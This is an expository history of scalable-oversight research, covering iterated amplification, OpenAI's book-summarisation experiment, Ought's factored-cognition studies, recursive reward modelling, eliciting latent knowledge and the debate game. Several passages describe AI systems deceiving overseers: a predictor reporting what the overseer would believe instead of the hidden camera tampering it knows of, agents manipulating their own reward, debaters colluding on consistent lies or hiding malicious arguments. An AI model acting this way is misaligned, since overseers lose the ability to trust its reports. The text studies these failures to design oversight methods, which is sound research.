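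Producing those answers roughly doubled the computation per question, far below the tenfold slowdown that Christiano considered unworkable. But these decompositions were very easy to learn, and the paper predicted that realistic ones would need far more examples.

The experiment addressed one reasonable worry about amplification, that a network learning from its own answers might never get started or might drift. Training worked even though X, unlike AlphaGo, had no game rules to measure its progress against. Right answers were defined only by how H split questions and combined the results.

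This doesn't answer Yudkowsky's objection that amplification can rely only on its own judgment. Programmers who already knew how to solve these puzzles wrote the rules for splitting them. With permutations, for example, anyone who applies the halving rule to correct subanswers must get a correct answer. Yudkowsky doubted that a person's way of splitting a hard question has the same property. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their experiments did not show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks, or whether a network could learn to do it from them. Ought was investigating the first question with human participants.

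They did argue that it was likely to work. Their example is a choice between two designs for a public transport system. A person could ask copies of X to compare the designs' usefulness and cost and to look for risks, and each copy could get help with its part. Combining the answers takes value judgments, such as how to weigh immediate costs against distant ones, and they hoped X would learn those judgments along with the facts. The collaboration doesn't have to be efficient, because even if ten copies do only 10% better than one, their answer is still worth learning from.

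As further support, they pointed out that organisations often outperform individuals, and that copies of X would have no office politics. This comparison doesn't settle much, because people in organisations have years to learn their jobs, unlike the copies in Christiano's relativity example.

### Summarising a book in pieces

In 2018, OpenAI put off using real people because they would complicate a first experiment. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues brought them in for *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, published in September 2021. Christiano had managed the team with Jan Leike but left OpenAI before the paper came out.

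OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 to summarise novels. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, roughly 1,500 words, and most of the books were many times longer. A fixed program therefore cut each book into passages, preferably at chapter breaks or blank lines. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary was left.

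| Level | What the model summarises | Tasks in an average book | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 600 tokens of the book | about 200 | 128 tokens |
| 1 | 10 to 13 summaries from level 0 | about 20 | 192 tokens |
| 2 | up to 8 summaries from level 1 | a few | 384 tokens |
| 3 | the remaining summaries | usually 1 | 384 tokens |

The model's input also included as many earlier summaries from the same layer of the tree as would fit, to provide some context on the story so far. The same model wrote the summaries at every layer.

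The training used the method that Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues had applied to shorter texts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Paid labellers wrote summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of the model's summaries for RLHF. Wu and colleagues began with the opening passages of each book, added the first level-1 summary when the results looked reasonable, and later trained on the whole tree.

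At level 0, a labeller read a passage of the book and judged whether a summary covered the important points, was accurate and made sense. At higher levels, the labeller read only the summaries from the level below, which a model had usually written, and judged the new summary against those. The labeller could also consider whether the new summary described larger themes instead of listing events. None of this required reading the whole book, which took more than twelve hours, plus over an hour to write a summary. In the time labellers spent on 100,000 of these smaller judgments, they could have read and summarized at most 2,000 books.

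The drawback of this saving is that labellers at the higher levels judge a summary's accuracy against the summaries below it, even if those are wrong. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the model wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. A labeller one level up has no way of knowing about the error and would have reason to reward a summary that repeats it.

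Wu and colleagues would have preferred people to judge each summary against the corresponding part of the book, with the model's lower-level summaries as an aid. Labellers could then have checked the text when something looked odd. The model's context length was too short for this, and the approach would also have complicated the software and made the labellers' job harder. OpenAI later tried helping evaluators in another way, with models that write critiques.

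### How good the summaries were

The final test used 40 popular books from 2020, all too recent to be in the training data. Two labellers read each book in full, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. The best model, with 175 billion parameters, scored 6 on just over 5% of its summaries and 5 on just over 15%. A typical human summary scored about 6, according to OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), so most of the model's summaries were well below human quality. Many of them read like lists of events, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

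Ratings for whole books were also much lower than ratings at any single level of the tree, because mistakes from every level end up in the final summary. No summary below the top level was guaranteed to be right, unlike the exact lookups at the bottom of the 2018 experiments.

Training on the whole tree didn't help. A model trained only on the first level-1 summary of each book and the passages beneath it did about as well, and the last model trained on full trees was noticeably worse than the one before. Wu and colleagues suggested that poor summaries at the lower levels made human judgments higher up less reliable. Labellers did agree less often when the summaries they read were less coherent. But this explanation doesn't account for why more training made the model worse, and the team couldn't rule out a bug.

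This is the paper's most disappointing result for amplification. People depend most on the model's help at the higher levels, but feedback from those levels brought no measurable gain beyond what the model had already learned from the first two.

OpenAI called the project "the first large-scale empirical work on scaling alignment techniques". It showed that people could supervise parts of a task that would take them more than a day to judge as a whole, but it didn't show that their supervision improved as the model did.

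### What the book project kept and what it dropped

Wu and colleagues described their method as a specific version of iterated amplification. It keeps the amplification step, in which people use a model's answers to smaller tasks to supervise larger ones, and repeats it up the tree. But a program chooses the pieces, so neither a person nor the model decides what to ask, which was the expert's main job in 2018. A fixed split is convenient for books, but it can miss a clue that only matters two hundred pages later, or a resentment that builds through details too small for any chapter summary.

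The project also dropped distillation of the whole tree, so the model never summarised a whole book in a single call. Doing so would have required a model that could read the whole book, and it would have saved little computation, because most of the computation went into the bottom-level passages. Each call was therefore a task that a person could also do in ten or fifteen minutes. The finished system is more like HCH₃ with a model in Hugh's place than like the agent that ALBA was meant to produce.

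### Essay and experiment compared

| Part | Essays, 2014–2016 | 2018 paper | 2021 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who splits the task | a person | a program, and a network that imitates it | a fixed program |
| How the model learns | mainly from scores, with imitation to get started | imitation only | imitation, then scores from a reward model |
| Successive models | a chain, A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on | one model, trained continuously | one model, retrained as data came in |
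| What the finished system does | answers in one call | answers in one call | works through a tree of calls |
| Access to the model's reasoning | necessary for safety | none | none, though readers can trace a summary down the tree |

The clearest addition to the algorithm is H′, a network that imitates the person in the amplified system. H′ greatly reduces the human time needed but adds another way for the scheme to fail. The 2016 argument for safety relied on a person being part of every amplified system. In the 2018 version, most of X's training answers come from H′ instead, so H′ has to be trustworthy as well.

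The idea of training a single agent continuously predates the experiment. Christiano described it in March 2017, and said then that he had suggested something similar before. He warned that an agent that helps to define its own reward might learn to manipulate it, and that one precaution would be to consult an older copy of the agent. The averaged version of X in the 2018 paper closely resembles that precaution, although its purpose there was stability.

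Other changes simplified the method. Christiano's slides from that January (Christiano, 2017) still presented it as a way to build up reward functions, whereas X learned only by imitation. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) uses the name "imitative amplification" for training a model to imitate a person who has that model's help. It combines this training with regular inspections, in which the person and the model look for deception in the model under training. Neither of OpenAI's experiments included such inspections, so they did not advance informed oversight beyond its state in 2016.

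The book project used scores again, and its results offer some evidence that Christiano was right to prefer them. On the bottom-level passages, a smaller model trained on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons did significantly better than one trained on 20,000 written summaries. Comparisons also took labellers about a third as long as writing summaries.

The other two new elements in 2018 were implementation choices, and another team could replace either without changing the proposal. X is a Transformer, the type of network behind current language models. It processes each puzzle once and reuses the result for many questions, which made training about ten times faster.

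A university group could probably have done the work in the 2018 paper without the resources of a company like OpenAI. The network had nine main layers, the puzzles used vocabularies of 10 to 30 symbols, and there were no human labels to pay for. However, Christiano might not have found the same collaborators at a university.

The book project, by contrast, needed GPT-3, and reinforcement learning improved the summaries more at 175 billion parameters than at 6 billion. OpenAI's supercomputing team helped with the infrastructure. The labellers earned an hourly wage and received extensive training, and many of them had worked on the earlier summarisation project. With a longer context than OpenAI's models had, Wu and colleagues could also have let the model check the original text, or tried to distil the whole tree into one call.

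## Amplification outside OpenAI

OpenAI's 2018 experiment used puzzles with known rules for splitting them into parts. Most questions people care about lack known rules for this, and Ought set out to learn whether people can split those up too. DeepMind published a method closely related to amplification in November 2018, and Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) after leaving OpenAI in 2021. These three groups are the closest available comparison for assessing OpenAI's contribution, although all of them had ties to Christiano or to OpenAI.

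Ought's ties were particularly close. According to *Ought — General Support (2018)*, Open Philanthropy recommended $525,000 for Ought in May 2018, alongside a separate grant from Christiano, Open Philanthropy's technical advisor. He also sat on Ought's board and gave $900,000 of the $3.8 million in donations that Ought (2020) announced two years later. Jeff Wu and Long Ouyang, later listed first and second on OpenAI's book-summarising paper, helped Ought with a language model and feedback on its experiments. Ought's work is therefore evidence about whether people had to be employed by OpenAI to work on amplification, but not about whether anyone would have arrived at the idea without Christiano.

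### Problems that nobody sees whole

Ought studied factored cognition, which means solving a hard problem by combining many small contributions from people who don't know the big picture. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question about an unfamiliar field of physics, which isn't long enough to learn the field. But she can give up to 100 tasks to copies of herself, who also have 15 minutes each and run so fast that she sees their answers immediately. If each copy can call on 100 more, then 10,101 people work about 2,500 hours in total, and none works for more than 15 minutes. Adding layers indefinitely gives something very similar to HCH.

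Ought tested the idea on people because it wanted data for training models to deliberate. The only concrete way it knew to get such data was to record people thinking in small, explicit steps, which a model could learn to imitate.

In late 2018, Ought (2018) ran seven one-hour online sessions, each with 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. In six of the sessions, participants worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. Each participant saw one piece of the problem in an app called Mosaic, usually for 90 seconds, and could answer it or split it further. The groups finished only a few of the questions they tried. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took a group at least one or two hours.

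In a second experiment, Relay, participants worked in sequence instead of in a tree. Each spent ten minutes on a mathematical programming puzzle, then left notes for the next person. Participants made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles, an average of about 70 minutes of work per puzzle, and solved four.

It's hard to attribute either result to decomposition. The Mosaic groups ran out of time, and some Relay participants couldn't have solved the puzzles alone. Others inherited mistakes from strangers whose work they had no quick way to check. Ought called the experiments exploratory and tentatively judged factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

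Without distillation, Ought's participants had to work through every branch by hand, which is partly why the experiments were slow. To save time, Ought introduced "oracles", participants with full background information who answered the less interesting subquestions directly. An oracle takes the place of the distilled agent, but the experiment then tests only the branches the oracles don't answer, and someone has to choose those well.

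### Judging answers instead of producing them

In March 2019, Ought switched from having people produce answers to having them judge answers, still piece by piece. For example, a participant would decide which of two proposed answers was better instead of listing all the nouns in a sentence.

Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons for the switch. If an expert or a model can already produce good answers, nobody needs to rebuild that ability out of small steps. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. Producing answers to interesting questions also required extremely large trees. Finally, developers can use judgments as a reward because judgments define how bad each imperfect imitation is, whereas demonstrations only give a model something to imitate.

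In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a music reviewer thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review. Two experts had read all of it. One gave an honest answer and the other a plausible wrong one. The experts could mislead the judge, but they couldn't misquote the review. The judge could ask up to six questions to find out which answer was honest. Both experts answered each question, and a new judge had to choose between those answers in the same way. Eventually, a judge had to decide without asking any more questions.

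This is close to debate because two experts compete for a judge's verdict. The main difference is that a debate judge usually sees the whole exchange, while each of Ought's judges saw only one part of it.

By October 2019, Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably. It had expected good strategies to emerge as participants played, but most strategies depended too much on the rules of this game. The trees also stayed large. In an extreme case, 22 people completed 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching a verdict on the original question. Ought responded by letting the two experts agree to explore one branch and concede the rest. It also planned simpler tests with shallower trees.

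### Arguments about film reviews

The simpler test was Ought's most informative experiment. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, with at least 90% confidence either way. The expert then built an argument for the claim out of subclaims, each supported by quotations, and another expert added quotations against it. A judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely the claim was to be true, given the evidence for it.

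At least four judges rated each step. Ought (2020) combined their estimates into one number, passed the step if that number was above a threshold, and accepted the claim only if every step passed. Judges made 2,722 judgments on the 49 arguments in the main analysis.

| What the judges worked from | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| the claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
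| the claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| the claim, subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These results look better than they are, because Ought chose the best way of combining the estimates for each row after seeing the data. It looked for settings that accepted as many true claims as possible while keeping at least 80% of the accepted claims true. For the arguments with subclaims, the best setting in effect took the lowest judge's estimate for each step and passed the step if that estimate was at least 23%. With the median estimate and a threshold of 75%, accuracy would have been 55%. The data also don't show whether adding subclaims helped compared with quotations alone.

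Deeper arguments are harder to accept because every step must pass. If judges independently pass each valid step 80% of the time, they accept a valid four-step argument 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Lowering the threshold leads them to accept more valid arguments but also more false ones. A deep tree therefore needs very reliable judgments at each step, and Ought's judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

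Ought studied the mistakes under a more ordinary setting, where the method accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones. In eight of the nine, the judges had overlooked missing evidence. For example, one expert argued that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The reviewer was excited that the film was spreading, but because of its artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could reply only with quotations, and so could not point out that the argument had skipped a step. Ought proposed to fix this by allowing explanations as well.

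Evidence spread across a whole review was harder to handle. Another false claim was that a film's characters were high-school activists, supported by quotations in which the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats". The full review made it clear that they were immature adults, but the clues were too scattered to fit into a short quotation. OpenAI's book project would later reveal the same weakness in a fixed method of dividing up novels.

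Ought hoped that larger trees would capture such evidence, and wanted to show that accuracy rises with depth, so that people would judge more accurately with five levels of argument than with two. Amplification depends on this result because each round is supposed to let people supervise harder work than the last. The experiment stopped at two levels, so it gives some evidence that people can judge arguments in pieces, but almost none about whether their accuracy rises with depth.

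### From human participants to language models

Ought had also begun trying to automate the human participants. In 2019, a system built on GPT-2 broke factual questions into simpler ones, looked them up on Google and combined the results. It answered about 30% of the questions in its dataset correctly. On estimation questions, such as how many cells a small frog has, the model reproduced human decomposition steps only 15% of the time. Ought considered these results weak but promising evidence.

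After the film reviews, Ought turned to forecasting and then to Elicit, an AI research assistant that finds and summarises academic papers. In its post "Supervise Process, not Outcomes", Ought explained why it preferred systems whose reasoning steps, rather than final results, are supervised by people. In 2022 it released a Python library for writing programs that combine several language model calls.

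EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, tested the same idea on GPT-3. It split arithmetic problems that the model couldn't otherwise solve into parts and had the model work on those. Like OpenAI's 2018 puzzles, arithmetic has reliable rules for splitting a problem, so success there doesn't show whether a model can split up an argument about a film.

A program that divides work among several model calls performs the amplification step without distillation. That may provide most of the practical value, at least for a research assistant whose users want to see its steps.

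In September 2023, Ought (2023) sold its intellectual property to Elicit, by then a separate company, and transferred most of its staff there. Christiano was one of the three independent directors who approved the sale. Ought expected to do very little for the next few years.

### Recursive reward modelling at DeepMind

DeepMind's version began with RLHF, which its researchers had developed with OpenAI in 2017. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes training a reward model to learn what a user wants and, separately, an agent to learn how to achieve it. This works only if the user can judge the results, which is hard when the result is a large piece of machine code or a new gene released into an ecosystem.

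Their solution, recursive reward modelling, uses agents trained on narrower tasks to help with the judging:

1. A user trains agent A₁ with ordinary reward modelling, on a task she can judge alone.
2. A₁ helps her judge the results of a harder task, and her feedback trains the reward model for A₂.
3. A₂ helps her judge the results of a still harder task, and so on.

Suppose a user wants to train an agent to write a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take her too long, so she has assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the prose. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and she can train the assistants with reward modelling too. OpenAI later built something much like the plot summariser in its book project, which Jan Leike co-managed after moving there from DeepMind.

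The scheme assumes that evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues note that this assumption fails for a bare yes-or-no answer, which is as hard to check as to work out, but they expect it to hold if the agent must also explain its answer. Ought tested roughly this with its film-review arguments, and the judges found even the explanations difficult.

In the amplification described in OpenAI's 2018 paper, X learned to reproduce answers that the expert had assembled from subanswers, so someone had to know how to split up the problem. In DeepMind's recursive reward modelling, the new agent learns from the user's evaluations of its work, and she has to split up only the evaluation. She can train an agent to write a novel without knowing how to write one, and the agent may find methods she would not have thought of.

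It also differs from Christiano's 2016 scheme in who does the long-term planning. Christiano's agent tried to maximise only its next score, so planning ahead was left to the overseer. Leike and colleagues' agents maximise reward over time and work out for themselves which actions lead to good results. The researchers argue that short-sighted agents might be safer but would leave too much of this work to the user and limit what the agents could achieve. Their version should therefore be more capable, but it lacks one of Christiano's protections against an agent with plans its overseer doesn't understand.

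The assistants need to cover everything that matters. If nobody checks the novel's plot for consistency, training does not reward the agent for keeping it consistent, and may even favour inconsistency if that helps with something the assistants do check. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose a list of things to check and another look for omissions. They also leave open whether small errors in judging A₁ grow into larger errors in A₂. They argue that if errors stay bounded, one can show by induction that the whole series is aligned. The argument has the same form as Christiano's and much the same gap, and the paper reports no experiment that tests it.

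Leike and colleagues call recursive reward modelling an instance of iterated amplification that uses reward modelling in place of supervised or imitation learning. But when they developed the idea, they understood amplification quite differently, as a way of imitating how an expert reasons. They gave that approach its own section in the paper after consulting Christiano and Ought's founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller. They also took an analogy with computational complexity theory from Irving and colleagues' work on debate, and thanked Christiano, Irving and Amodei for comments.

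DeepMind's route was therefore partly separate. It shared RLHF with OpenAI and had Christiano's advice, but its researchers didn't simply adopt his scheme. Within a few months of their paper, Ought had also moved from producing answers to evaluating them, and by 2021 OpenAI was using scores in its own experiments again. Christiano had preferred scores since 2016. All three groups made this change, so OpenAI can't be the main explanation for it. But the groups had contacts in common, so the changes don't count as three independent discoveries.

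### Knowledge a model has but doesn't report

Amplification and recursive reward modelling both assume that an overseer with enough help can find out whatever she needs to know about a model's work. In December 2021, ARC published a report about a case in which this assumption fails.

ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes a model that predicts what cameras will show after a sequence of actions. An overseer might choose the actions whose predicted footage looks best. But some actions would tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The model may know about the tampering, because it needs to in order to predict the footage. The footage doesn't show the tampering, so the problem is to get the model to report what it knows.

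Asking the model directly isn't enough. Suppose the overseer trains it to answer questions about events off camera, and rewards the answers she knows to be right. The model could learn to answer from its own information about what happened, or it could learn to answer with what she would believe after watching the footage. Both methods earn full reward whenever her beliefs are correct. They give different answers only when something has fooled her, and in those cases she can't grade the answers correctly.

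Amplification gives her more time and more helpers, who can examine the footage frame by frame and reason about what they find, which may expose some tampering. However, a network trained on a vast amount of data can pick up patterns that nobody knows how to put into words, and a tree of people reasoning in small steps may never rediscover them. Christiano worried that amplification would eventually miss some of this knowledge. The distilled agents would then lack knowledge that a rival system trained directly on the data would have.

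Christiano had anticipated something like this in *Prize for probable problems*, where he listed ways amplification might fail. One was that an amplified person might need a model of the world as good as an unaligned system's to notice bad behaviour, and that building such a model might run into the same fundamental problems that concerned MIRI. By 2021 he was using the term "epistemic competitiveness" for, roughly, the requirement that overseers know as much as the systems they oversee. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session that spring, he called the idea central to his thinking.

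This explains why Christiano chose the problem better than it explains why he left OpenAI. He said he left mainly because he wanted to do more conceptual and theoretical work, and didn't say that amplification had failed. In an earlier interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he was still relatively optimistic about it. In the 2021 question-and-answer session, he gave about a 50% chance of finding an algorithm that looks on paper as if it should align powerful systems, and thought most people around him would give a lower figure.

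ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to translate between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Christiano had already identified much of this difficulty in his March 2016 essay on informed oversight, when he was a student at Berkeley and had not yet interned at OpenAI. In that essay, getting explanations of an agent's actions was one part of the amplification loop. ARC's programme grew out of this earlier work. There he treated getting such explanations as a problem in its own right and looked for a method that would work even in the worst case.

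## How the debate game was devised and how it works

Irving came to debate through amplification. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (March 2019), he said he had thought a lot about amplification and discussed it at length with Christiano. He worried that splitting every question into a tree of subquestions would make amplified systems too inefficient to keep up with unsafe ones.

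Irving had also been considering a more direct approach, in which developers would train one model to answer questions and a second to explain any answers people couldn't judge. But people might not understand the explanations either, so a third model would have to explain those, and he couldn't see where this would stop. For a long time the idea seemed ridiculous to him.

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which used search in training as well as in play, changed Irving's mind. He realised that the second model could look for flaws in an answer instead of explaining it, and the third could look for flaws in the second model's criticism. That would make the process a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and AlphaGo had shown how good machine learning can be at such games.

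The training method he described fits AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, better than the original AlphaGo of 2016. If he meant AlphaGo Zero, the idea took shape no more than about seven months before Irving, Christiano and Amodei presented it in *AI safety via debate* in May 2018. They too wrote that they had found debate while trying to understand amplification better.

Much of what went into debate came from outside OpenAI. Christiano had worked out the tree of subquestions before he joined the company. He later recalled already arguing for debates in 2015, because a mistake deep in an amplification tree might never come up in training, whereas a debater with something to gain would steer towards it. DeepMind's published work on AlphaGo provided an example of a system learning by playing against itself, though OpenAI also had its own, which had learned the video game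 Dota 2.

OpenAI's clearest contribution at this stage was to employ Irving and Christiano at the same time. Their colleagues John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, and Harri Edwards gave detailed comments on the paper, and another colleague, Alex Ray, was among those who played informal versions of the game. But Jan Leike and Victoria Krakovna, who were then at DeepMind, also commented on early versions. The paper also credits discussions at a retreat that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute ran in January 2018.

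Irving and Amodei disagreed about how much help human supervision would need. In August 2026 Irving, by then a co-founder of the research organisation Resolution, told 80,000 Hours that they had sketched the dispute on blackboards at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei thought developers could train a model on good behaviour, scale it up and expect the good behaviour to carry over. Irving expected something to change once models passed human ability, because none of their training data would cover that situation.

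### Question, answers, argument, verdict

The simplest version of the game has two debaters, Alice and Bob, and one judge.

1. Alice and Bob see a question.
2. Each gives an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses, so each debater learns to maximise its chance of winning.

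Suppose a judge is deciding where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when the debater who is behind doesn't expect another statement to change the judge's mind. It doesn't end as soon as the judge feels sure, because she may have felt sure about Bali before she heard about the passport.

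Nobody has to go through every beach and every airfare. Alice can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, even if Hawaii is the best choice, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. In training, this rule teaches Alice to give her best answer at the start, though it would be a strange rule for two people trying to learn from each other.

After training, developers can stop the game at step 2 and use the answer. They can also run many debates on the same question to get a more reliable answer, or judge one themselves to find out what the answer depends on.

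The format can handle answers that are too long for the judge to read. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving imagined each debater writing a 300-page book. If Alice's book has a subtly malicious argument in the middle, Bob only has to point to that page. Knowing she could lose this way should lead Alice to write a better book.

People don't have time to judge every debate, so Irving and colleagues proposed training a reward model to predict human verdicts, as in RLHF. This assumes that judging is easier than debating. If a reward model needed human-level ability to judge well, developers would have to solve much of the alignment problem for the judge before they could train the debaters. Irving considered this an important and unresolved concern.

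Irving later changed his mind about step 4. In the 2018 game, the judge stays silent until the verdict. Irving, by then at DeepMind, said in AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022) that this was obviously wrong, because judges need to ask questions and say what they think so far. A debater who learns that the judge has misunderstood something can then correct it before the verdict. Filan, the host, worried that this would also help debaters manipulate the judge. Irving replied that he wouldn't feel safe if the only thing limiting a malicious debater was its poor understanding of people.

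### The claim everything depends on

Irving and colleagues' central assumption was that "in the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this is true, a debater who lies should expect to lose to a good opponent, so honesty is the better strategy. They hoped that both debaters would then tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium, a situation in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

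Alice and Bob choose their own answers and can agree, so the game doesn't require either of them to lie, whereas a lawyer in a courtroom may have to defend the weaker case. A liar has to keep an invented story consistent with everything else the judge can check, while the opponent chooses which part to question.

Whether that is enough depends on the judge. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, which psychologists call belief bias. If Alice opens with a popular falsehood, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind. Irving and colleagues suggested using several judges, choosing better ones, or training them, but didn't claim any of these would be enough.

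Some true answers are also hard to defend because they rest on many weak pieces of evidence. Bob needs to defeat only one of Alice's points, so he can attack the weakest and ignore the rest. The proposed fix is for Alice to say how confident she is in each point, so that a weak one is open to attack only if she overstates it. One early reader replied that even a well-calibrated debater will be overconfident about some of her points, and that Bob can spend all his time looking for those.

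Even if honesty is the best strategy, training may not settle on it. If both debaters learn to be honest, they will no longer encounter lies and could forget how to expose them. One could then go back to lying and win for a while. Training against older versions of the model might help, as it did with the first AlphaGo, though later versions of AlphaGo did not need it.

Irving and colleagues admitted that training an AI to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous. They considered rewarding both debaters whenever both seemed honest, but nobody has an independent test for honesty, so the debaters could earn that reward by agreeing on a consistent set of lies. They kept the game adversarial because debate relies on each debater having a reason to expose the other.

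A debater should also be able to win by saying that a question is too hard, as long as she can defend that answer. Otherwise, debaters would have to bluff about questions that nobody can settle. But if the judge accepts this excuse too readily, the debaters will never answer anything difficult.

### How a weak judge can settle a hard question

Irving and colleagues supported their proposal with an analogy from computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a program that must finish in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its cube. A program that tries every possible combination usually takes exponential time, which soon becomes impractical as the question gets longer.

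On its own, the judge can answer questions in the class P. If one model proposes a solution, such as a completed Sudoku, the judge only has to check it, and can then answer questions in the class NP. Adding an opponent lets the judge answer harder questions, as the table shows. H is the judge's program, q is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

| Who speaks to the judge | What the judge helps decide | Class | Closest training method |
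|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | H(q) | P | supervised learning |
| Alice | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | reinforcement learning |
| Alice, then Bob | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | a two-round game |
| both, for a polynomial number of turns | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE | a game of variable length |

PSPACE contains every question that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Mathematicians believe this class is much larger than NP, but they haven't proved it.

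A small example shows how the last row works. Each variable below is 0 (false) or 1 (true). The symbol ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

$$\exists x\;\forall y\;\exists z:\quad (x \lor y) \land (y \lor z) \land (\lnot y \lor \lnot z)$$

The formula is true if there is a value of x such that, whatever y is, some value of z makes all three brackets true. Alice argues that it is true and Bob that it is false. Alice chooses x and z, because suitable values of these only have to exist, and Bob chooses y, because the formula has to hold for every value of y.

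1. Alice chooses x = 1, which makes the first bracket true whatever happens next.
2. Bob chooses y = 0.
3. Alice chooses z = 1. The second bracket needs at least one of y and z to be 1, and the third needs at least one of them to be 0.
4. The judge puts in 1, 0 and 1, finds that all three brackets are true, and declares Alice the winner.

If Bob had chosen y = 1, Alice would have won with z = 0. He has no winning reply, so the claim is true. But Alice has to play well, because if she had started with x = 0, Bob could have chosen y = 0 and made the first bracket false.

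The order of the moves also matters. If the formula were ∃x ∃z ∀y, Alice would have to choose z before Bob chose y. Bob could then always win by copying her value of z, which would make one of the last two brackets false, so that version of the claim is false.

With three variables, the judge could try all eight combinations. With 100 variables there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰, but the judge still checks only the one that the debaters reach after 100 moves. Every problem in PSPACE can be written as such a formula, and the number of variables grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Irving and colleagues needed only this textbook result to prove that, for any problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge can reach the right answer when both debaters play optimally.

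The debaters still have to do the difficult work. Finding the right first move may mean examining an astronomical number of continuations, and the theorem assumes they have unlimited computing power. It also assumes a judge who never makes mistakes. Later complexity results, beginning with *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), limit the computing time the honest debater needs.

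Irving and colleagues described the comparison as only an analogy and didn't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. Models also struggle to sustain long debates. Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that their accuracy still dropped sharply after a few turns.

Some ordinary questions are badly suited to the game. Suppose Alice says that the average person is 1.6 metres tall. To challenge her, Bob has to dispute the average for half of the world's population, then for half of that half, and so on, so they need about 33 rounds to get from eight billion people to one. Irving thought it would be embarrassing if an elaborate safety scheme couldn't answer such a simple question quickly.

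Chance offers a shortcut. The judge can pick one person at random and penalise Alice by the square of the difference between her figure and that person's height. If a is her answer and h is the height of the person picked, her expected penalty is

$$E[(a-h)^2] = (a - E[h])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(h)$$

Alice can't change the variance, so she does best by giving the true average, E[h]. Irving was less sure how to handle intuitions that can't be reduced to a calculation, such as a model's prediction of rain tomorrow based on all the past weather it has seen.

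### One path through the tree

The complexity class PSPACE can also be defined using recursion, in which a procedure calls itself on smaller versions of a problem. Amplification resembles this definition, and debate resembles the one based on games. Irving and colleagues therefore expected the two proposals to have similar capabilities, at least in theory.

They used counting prime numbers as an example. There are six below 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. In amplification, a person asks how many there are from 0 to 7 and how many from 8 to 15, and adds the answers, 4 and 2. Each range splits in half again until each question is about a single number, which the person can check. The full tree has 31 questions.

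Suppose Alice claims in a debate that a range of numbers contains seven primes. She has to say how many are in each half, and Bob says which half she got wrong.

| Range | Alice's count | True count | How Alice divides her count | Half that Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 | 4 + 3 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 | 2 + 1 | 8 to 11 |
| 8 to 11 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 | 8 to 9 |
| 8 to 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 1 | 9 |

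Alice now has to defend the claim that 9 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 3 × 3. Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but her two numbers must add up to the total she has already given, so at least one of them is always wrong. The judge does four additions and checks one number. If the debate were about how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰, the judge would do 100 additions and still check only one number.

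The debate follows a single path through the tree, and Bob chooses the path. If any of Alice's subanswers is false, a strong enough opponent will choose the path that leads to it. If Bob can't find a false subanswer, that is evidence that the whole tree is correct, including the parts that nobody looked at. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) makes a similar comparison with Ought's factored cognition, because a debate also narrows down to a claim that is easy to check.

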